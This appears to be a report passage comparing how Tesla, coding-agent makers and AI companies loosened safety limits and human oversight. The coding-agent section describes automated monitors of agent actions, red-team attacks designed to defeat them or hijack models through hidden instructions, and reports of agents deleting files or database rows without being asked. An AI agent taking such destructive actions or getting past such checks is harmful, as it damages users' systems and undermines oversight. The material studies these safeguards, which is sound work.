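Tesla tightened its limits in 2016 and 2023 after crashes and official investigations. It loosened them five times, twice after requests or complaints from users, as the theory of user pressure predicts. Musk also had a financial reason to please users, since his pay package set a target of 10 million active FSD subscriptions. Tesla made the changes of May 2025 and May 2026 silently, although its executives admitted them within days. On the public record, both changes look like erosion, because Tesla neither met a condition it had set in advance nor published new safety evidence. It may have unpublished studies that would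 change this judgment. In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA demanded the reasons for changes to FSD's alerts in poor visibility and any testing behind them. The agency also listed Musk's reply about texting among 15 public statements and asked whether each one implied more automation than the system had.

### Tesla's case and the crash data

Tesla has a reasonable argument for replacing the wheel sensor. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention, because a driver can rest one there while reading a phone, and the NTSB had asked for something better years before. Tesla also argues that strict warnings can backfire. Some owners switched FSD off to type in a destination, drove manually while typing, and switched it back on. A warning that leads people to do that may cause more danger than it prevents. But neither argument establishes how long a driver can safely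 look away, and an 80-second allowance is far longer than anyone needs to change a song.

Tesla also argues that its software now drives so well that it needs less supervision. Executives have said that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one a human drives, and Musk has claimed 85 percent fewer crashes in a chart. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) drew on a Reuters investigation to explain why such figures mislead. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag inflated, then compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category. In an invented example, average drivers have 100 towing crashes over some distance, and airbags inflate in 40 of them. An equally safe fleet would also have 40 airbag crashes, but comparing those with the other drivers' 100 towing crashes would make it look 60 percent safer.

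The letter lists other problems. Teslas are newer than the average American car, and newer cars of any brand have more safety equipment. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla would therefore not count a crash if the driver took the wheel six seconds before impact because the system had made a mistake. Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that reports them. NHTSA can't correct for any of this, because it doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, and Tesla regularly has the details of its crashes redacted as business secrets.

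Even a perfect crash rate for FSD would describe the software and a supervising driver together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99 out of 100, which gives one crash per million miles. If fewer prompts lead drivers to catch only 95 out of 100, there will be one crash per 200,000 miles. That is five times as many crashes, and the software would have to make a fifth as many dangerous mistakes to offset the increase. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, a good record under strict monitoring can't by itself justify looser monitoring. Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, made much the same objection to drivers texting when she told Rogelberg that earlier safety assessments stop applying once the driver's role changes.

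A better test would compare crashes per mile just before and after each loosening, on similar roads and with the software otherwise unchanged. Tesla should be able to try this, since it knows which version each car was running. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would provide some of the data needed, but Tesla may ask the agency to keep its answers confidential.

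NHTSA's open investigations are the best public evidence on whether FSD still needs a watchful driver. One concerns how FSD handles glare, fog and dust, and covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) upgraded that investigation to the stage that can precede a recall. In nine crashes, one of them fatal, FSD either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver too late. Tesla began work on a fix the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the fix might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also thinks Tesla may have under-reported crashes because of gaps in its data.

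The other large investigation is about cars running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened it in October for about 2.9 million cars. By December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) listed 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media. The agency wants to know whether FSD gives drivers enough warning to step in. That seems the right question for a supervised system, though it is harder to answer when the driver is texting.

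Reports of deaths have continued. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash in New Jersey that killed a school board member, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found three further cases in federal filings in November. The system can be engaged without causing the crash, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to find out whether it did. These cases show that FSD still makes mistakes a person needs to catch, but they don't yield a crash rate, so they can't show that it is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

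### Removing the human monitor

Uber's self-driving tests are a fully investigated case of a company cutting supervision. In late 2017, Uber reduced the number of operators in each test car from two to one. It saw the second operator's job mainly as recording data, and gave that job to the remaining operator as well. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

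The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber hadn't designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving. The operator was looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the collision.

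The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators badly, and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when automation usually works. Uber filmed its operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Nobody can know whether a second operator would have saved Herzberg, but one would at least have seen the phone, and no other safeguard in the car made up for removing that person. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again.

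Tesla has removed its safety monitors in stages. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. On January 22, 2026, after about a month of tests with nobody in the car, it began carrying passengers without a monitor in what Elluswamy called "a few" of its cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). InsideEVs noted that a second car followed at least one of them. By late summer, a volunteer project had logged 170 Austin rides in 54 cars over two weeks and found no monitor in any of them. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* adds that the project records only the rides people happen to log, and that its founder had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. An empty driver's seat also doesn't rule out a remote operator.

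A gradual rollout like this can produce safety evidence, because without a supervisor the software's mistakes show up in the record. But Tesla hasn't published what safety record it required before each step. In July, Elluswamy told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", but he didn't define "notable". Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* put the unsupervised total at 1 million miles by about September. In December, InsideEVs reported that the robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, a count that may include rides with a monitor. Even 10 million miles is too few to show much about deaths. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet with an average death rate would have a nearly 90 percent chance of driving 10 million miles without one. Minor crashes are common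 enough to be informative much sooner, but Tesla redacts the descriptions.

NHTSA is now also reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones, and it estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). On September 3, Tesla put a few Cybercabs into service in Austin. These have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger couldn't take over even in an emergency. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the vehicles met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

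### How drivers adapt to automation and warnings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has watched ordinary drivers for weeks at a time. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues at IIHS and MIT studied 20 people in Massachusetts, half of whom drove a Volvo that could steer itself within its lane. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. With the steering assistance on, they were over 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

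IIHS published a second pair of studies in 2024, on the effects of attention warnings. In one, Mueller and colleagues recorded 14 volunteers, all new to Autopilot, driving a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and very few warnings escalated. The system worked very well as judged by compliance, but as the weeks went by, the volunteers looked away and did other things more often around the time of a warning. They seem to have learned how much inattention the system allowed and when a nudge would be enough to stop a warning. In the other study, 29 people driving Volvos multitasked more with the automation on than off.

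The Tesla drivers still noticed the warnings, so this differs from simple habituation. They responded with as little effort as possible, much as someone might approve an AI agent's request without reading it. A manufacturer that counts only ignored warnings would miss the problem. If drivers learn the limits of a monitoring system within a month, a looser limit probably teaches them to look away for longer.

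In support of Tesla's case, about half of the warnings came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Many of the prompts that annoyed users were therefore false alarms, at least about their hands, and a good camera could eliminate them without reducing protection. However, the samples are small, and none of the studies was large enough to measure crashes. The volunteers also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

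In March 2024, IIHS also published ratings of the safeguards themselves, covering 14 systems from nine carmakers. To score well, a system had to check where the driver was looking and whether their hands were ready. It had to warn an inattentive driver in two ways, such as a light and a sound, within 15 seconds. If the driver still didn't respond, the car had to slow down and call for help.

| IIHS rating (2024) | Systems |
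|---|---|
| Good | None |
| Acceptable | Lexus Teammate |
| Marginal | GM Super Cruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link |
| Poor | The other 11, including Autopilot and FSD |

The ratings assess design, and nobody has shown that cars with better ratings crash less. IIHS also tested the Teslas with software from before the 2023 recall. Still, 80 seconds of phone use without a warning is more than five times the delay IIHS would accept.

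### Who pays for a crash, and who sets the rules

With a Level 2 system, most of the responsibility for a crash falls on the driver. The maker gains customers by cutting irritating prompts, while the driver bears much of the extra risk. American courts can shift some of the responsibility to the maker. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal. But the verdict came six years after the crash, and such verdicts are rare, so a company can't use one to predict how much a given change to its warnings will cost.

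Some carmakers have accepted responsibility for crashes in advance. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany and later in Nevada and California. Drivers could watch a film on certain highways at limited speeds but had to take over when the system alerted them. Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused while it was driving, provided the driver had met that duty. In China, BYD made a similar promise in 2025 for its self-parking feature. In the earlier inequality, such a promise raises the penalty for loosening a limit too far, which gives the maker a strong reason to keep its system to roads and speeds the system can handle.

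A company that accepts liability may also restrict its product so much that few people buy it. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class it revised in early 2026, reportedly because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to build. In Britain, once the government authorizes a car as self-driving, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company answerable for how the car drives, whether or not the company offers to accept liability. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the car's mistakes.

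Regulators can also set the level of supervision. No federal rule in the United States requires a Level 2 car to monitor its driver, so NHTSA mostly acts after crashes. In Europe, a maker needs approval before it sells the system. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention and to warn one who has looked away from the road for about five seconds. The Dutch regulator, RDW, approved FSD under this regulation in April 2026, after 18 months of work that included 1.6 million kilometers of driving in Europe. Dutch drivers must also complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch FSD on (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

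The strength of such a rule depends on the regulator that applies it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, summarized correspondence that Reuters had obtained. Tesla refused to pay RDW's bill of €365,000 until it got an hour-by-hour account, and argued that its own test reports should replace an inspector's visit. RDW offered to watch some tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its software updates, an RDW employee answered that the regulator didn't want to go too deep into technical details. The subject mattered because Tesla had used updates to loosen monitoring in the United States. The assessment is also confidential, at Tesla's request, yet most of the other EU countries that allow FSD accepted the Dutch certificate. Eight allowed it by October. According to Matta (2026), in *Tesla FSD*, the European Commission was still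 asking for safety changes in December, while Musk hoped for approval across the EU and in China before the end of the year.

China has regulated updates more directly. In February 2025, its regulators told carmakers to register software updates with the government before sending them out, and barred them from using updates to hide defects. After three people died that March in a Xiaomi car that had been on driver assistance until seconds before the crash, officials told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as self-driving. A draft national standard issued in September 2025 would require Level 2 cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes and to lock out drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention, much as Tesla chose to do in 2016.

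## Agent permissions: usage data and an experiment on approval prompts

The makers of coding agents have reduced human supervision much as Tesla did, but they did it in months instead of years and published more of their data. The most complete figures are for Claude Code, which switched in August from asking users about each action to using an automated check.

### From manual approval to auto mode

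Manual approval was only the default. Users who tired of it could click "don't ask again" or write an allow rule, which let commands of a certain kind run without a prompt. A bypass setting turned off nearly all prompts at once. Anthropic gave that setting a name beginning with "dangerously" and told users to use it only in isolated environments.

On March 24, 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Actions that look safe go ahead. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task, and after repeated blocks the user gets a prompt. Anthropic began with a trial for teams, opened auto mode to everyone on July 10, and made it the default on individual and team plans on August 14. Large organizations had longer to prepare, but Anthropic's current documentation lists auto mode as the starting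 mode on every plan for Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. One exception is organizations that have applied the settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, where sessions still start with manual approval. In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps.

In March, the company recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. It didn't repeat this in the August announcement, where it advised people to review Claude's actions themselves only for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on.

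### Cursor and Codex

The coding tool Cursor changed its default sooner. According to the changelog in *Run Modes*, Cursor retired its "Ask Every Time" setting on May 22, 2026. New users can't choose it, but they can get the same behavior by leaving the list of allowed actions empty. A week later, Cursor released its own automated check, Auto-review, as the recommended default. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading prompts carefully after enough repetition. Some other changes let users require more approvals. Since October, for example, users have been able to make the agent ask before it reads files outside the project.

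Cursor also moved existing users toward the new mode. In June, Paul_Boudreaux complained in *Run mode not respected* that the prompt for approving a command now included a pre-ticked box that enabled Auto-review. Anyone who approved the command without unticking the box switched modes for all later work, even if they had deliberately chosen a stricter one. Cursor called the box an "intentional nudge" and conceded that it wasn't clear enough about consent. If people approve prompts without reading them, as Cursor argues, approving one is poor evidence that they wanted a looser limit.

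OpenAI's Codex still sends approval requests to a person by default, but it makes fewer of them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent may edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to go outside the folder or use the network. Users can have an automated reviewer answer these requests instead. Another setting removes every restriction and is labeled "not recommended".

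| Product | Who reviews riskier actions by default | How to get more human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | An automated check, since August 2026 | Switch to manual mode |
| Cursor | An automated check, since May 2026 | Use the allowlist mode and leave the list empty |
| Codex | The user | Choose the read-only setting, which also requires approval for edits and commands inside the project |

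Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of reviewer matters in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In an illustration from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the agent's isolated workspace. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7, and only 3 of those refusals ended with a question to the user. The researchers warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

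### What users did with the prompts

Many people had abandoned manual approval before Anthropic did. By Anthropic's count, 49.5 percent of active command-line users in June 2026 had written an allow rule for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Most of these rules seem to have been very broad. Five percent of users allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an agent can write a Python program to do whatever the shell can. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

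Codex users had similar habits. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", and that people switched to full access because they were frustrated with approval prompts.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

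That may be right, but interrupting is a poor substitute for approval as a safety check. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists, and a person can't interrupt a deletion that is over in a second. The trend could also arise because people with 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks that need more steering.

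The approval rate looks like more direct evidence of inattention. Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts; it had earlier reported 93 percent. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

However, people could read every prompt and still approve most of them. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. The automated checks approve about as often as people do. Cursor's blocks around 4 percent of the actions it reviews, according to Gomes and McPeak, and OpenAI's blocks around 1 percent. People may also reject plans more often than commands because they have stronger opinions about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only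 20 percent of those about how to do it. Permission prompts concern how to do the work, which most users have already left to the agent. To learn whether people read the prompts, someone had to plant a command that no careful reader would approve.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check.

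The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The check blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that the check alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6. The other numbers are derived from these.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

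The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5 percent. If every command had needed approval from both the check and a tester, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A person who has to answer every prompt therefore seems to add very little, at least for commands like these.

The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it explains only part of the failure, because testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts by then may have been less careful from the start.

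Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the product and published the results itself. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a destructive command, and some may have thought that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. On the other hand, people are usually more careful when they know they're being evaluated. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether a few people are reliably vigilant or everyone is vigilant occasionally. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a useless check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

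None of this seems likely to close such a wide gap. Developers working on their own code would have to be about six and a half times as vigilant as the testers to match the check. But the result may not extend to less obvious dangers. Many mistakes involve an ordinary command aimed at the wrong target, such as deleting a folder that the user wanted to keep. The user may be the only one who knows that, and a prompt gives them a chance to say so.

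Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto-mode sessions.

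This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes work, so the manual sessions probably included more tasks where a mistake could do serious damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Unless Anthropic publishes how often it flags sessions in each mode, nobody outside the company can tell which mode leads to more harm overall.

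Two outside firms tested the check for Anthropic. The check missed 12 percent of the attacks that Apollo Research had designed to defeat it, and 7 percent after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, only 0.09 percent of such attempts succeeded against the newest models, so the models provided nearly all the protection in that test.

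### Research on habituation

Long before AI agents existed, researchers had found that people tune out security prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them, and in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. Perplexity, which makes a browser agent, identifies the same weakness in confirmation prompts, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

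Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. The same caution applies to Anthropic's usage data, where the spread of allow rules shows that people wanted fewer interruptions, but not that they had decided an agent could safely run any program.

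The best field evidence on habituation to AI agents comes from code review, a related task. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4 percent in their latest tenth. Comments on the code fell by 22 percent. The submissions didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

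The agents may simply have improved, since their makers updated them during the year. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they have no direct measure of code quality. They think habituation is more likely because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce both changes too, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, though they may just have had more submissions waiting.

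If attention is limited, asking for approval more often can make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on a model of a reviewer who tires, not on a study of real reviewers. The rates from Anthropic's experiment can illustrate the idea. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 4 of them dangerous. If it asks about all 200, a tired user who catches 5 percent of the dangerous ones will stop 0.2 on average. If it asks only about the 20 that look riskiest, including 3 of the dangerous ones, a fresher user who catches 17 percent will stop about 0.5. Asking a tenth as often would more than double the number caught, although most would still get through.

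The wording of a prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command but not how the command would affect the files. Since the paper collected only reports of harm, they don't show how often prompts work. But they suggest that some users who read a prompt still can't judge it, which would help explain why even the fresh testers did so badly.

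Letting people set rules in advance may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that people wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or automated review. Half of Claude Code's command-line users had written allow rules, which may have the same weakness.

### Was this erosion or recalibration?

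The case for recalibration is stronger here than for any of Tesla's changes. Anthropic published evidence about the harm the prompts were supposed to prevent. It gave a week's notice, and anyone can return to manual approval with a keystroke. Anthropic also uses auto mode for its own work, and the mode's check once stopped Claude from wiping out training jobs running on hundreds of processors. For some people, the new mode is stricter than their old setup because it sets aside their broadest allow rules.

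The evidence shows that the approval prompts protected users less than they appeared to, and that an automated check can protect them more. It doesn't show, though, that manual approval was stricter than safety required. Without the automated check, the same experiment would have been an argument for better prompts.

Some of the evidence points to erosion. In its March launch posts, Anthropic didn't name a result that auto mode had to achieve before it could become the default. In August, the company said it had tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, which is a low standard if the average user has stopped reading them. Anthropic itself had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, yet the new default applies to everyone who never chose a mode, including those careful reviewers. People who had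 made bypass mode their default had the most to gain from a check, but they stay in that mode unless they accept an offer to switch.

Anthropic also published no comparison with other ways of keeping a person involved, such as fewer and clearer prompts or a check that passes the riskiest decisions to a person. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a similar check that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built before auto mode existed. His version approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a human.

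Auto mode also weakens another safeguard, the agent's own questions. In February, Anthropic described these questions as an important kind of oversight, and found that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. According to the documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The experiment couldn't measure how much this weakens oversight, because it tested only the response to a planted command.

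Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. At businesses that adopted auto mode, the people who use it submit about 25 percent more code changes, though the keenest adopters may already have been more productive. Competition could also have contributed, since Cursor changed its default in May and Anthropic followed in August. But users were writing allow rules and bypassing the prompts before either change, so pressure from users seems to explain the new defaults better.

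On balance, the August change looks like recalibration for ordinary programming. Anthropic had new safety evidence and didn't ignore any condition it had set earlier. The October extension to other apps is harder to defend. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the data it published come from Claude Code alone. In February, it had noted that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. A sent email can't be undone the way a change to a file usually can. At Garner Health, one of the customers Vorwerck interviewed, an engineering manager had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Unless Anthropic has unpublished evidence from the other apps, it loosened the limit there without showing that this was safe, which is closer to erosion.

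Even in programming, the company wants people to review high-stakes changes. Some do, including a cloud engineer at Gusto, a payroll and benefits company, who switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. But this relies on users noticing that the stakes have risen, changing the mode, and reading prompts more carefully than the testers did. Anthropic's figures don't show how often users do all three.

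## Published principles: pledges withdrawn and pledges kept

Companies have also withdrawn promises about their own conduct. In February 2025, Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons. A year later, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models it couldn't make safe.

### Google, OpenAI and military uses

In 2017, Google started work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter the following spring, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. These included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

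The list still allowed some military work. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. But the list seemed to constrain the company. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles.

On February 4, 2025, Google published new principles without the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the company's thinking in a post quoted in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people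 and "supports national security". The post didn't mention the promises about weapons and surveillance. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the same post.

Human Rights Watch replied that the decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, said it probably meant that Google would now work on technology that can kill people. Google's stated reason, that democracies should lead, also doesn't explain why it had to give up its ban on surveillance that violates international norms. That reason explains why Google might want to help the US military, but the old list already allowed much of that.

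Google has taken on much more military work since then. In July 2025, the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help bring AI to national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). That December, it launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform that runs on Google's Gemini. The platform grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million a day in six months, according to Constantin (*The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, 2026). On May 1, 2026, the department named Google as one of eight companies in agreements on AI for classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

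The missing list probably matters most in classified work. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported in April that Google would let the military use Gemini for lawful purposes, except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026). Those exceptions are much narrower than the 2018 list. Software that helps a person choose whom to bomb isn't a fully autonomous weapon, but it could well "directly facilitate injury". The surveillance exception protects only Americans. Google hasn't published the terms, so outsiders can't check what the exceptions require. The Intercept had to sue to get records of what Google and its competitors do for the military, which Biddle (2026) described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

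OpenAI had removed a similar limit a year before Google. Until January 2024, its usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses. The new version dropped that general ban but still prohibited using its services to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the rules clearer and more readable, and the public learned about the military change from The Intercept. The company then said it wanted to allow national security work it approved of, such as cybersecurity tools for a Pentagon research agency. By December 2024, it had agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones. In August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, along with xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

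Both changes fail Zhu's test for disclosure. Someone who read only Google's post or OpenAI's description of its rewrite wouldn't have learned that the company had removed a ban.

### Anthropic's promise to hold back unsafe models

Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its main if-then commitment was to pause if a model reached a set level of dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

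The promise always allowed exceptions, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how they became broader. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to press the US government to act.

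Anthropic had to act on the promise in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a new model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It kept the promise by putting the required safeguards, called ASL-3, in place. They included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security for the model's weights. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had lowered the security standard. ASL-3 already didn't have to stop highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and after the change it didn't have to stop any sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. It recorded the change and its reasoning in its changelog.

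Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite.

| | Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training and release | Delay only in two scenarios |
| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | A written case that the risks are acceptable | No requirement at this level |
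| Future safeguards | Requirements tied to higher levels | A public roadmap of nonbinding goals |
| Reporting on risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, which can include models used only inside the company |

Unlike the old policy, the new one requires Anthropic to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms even if competitors' models are just as bad. If Anthropic relies heavily on the comparison with competitors to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

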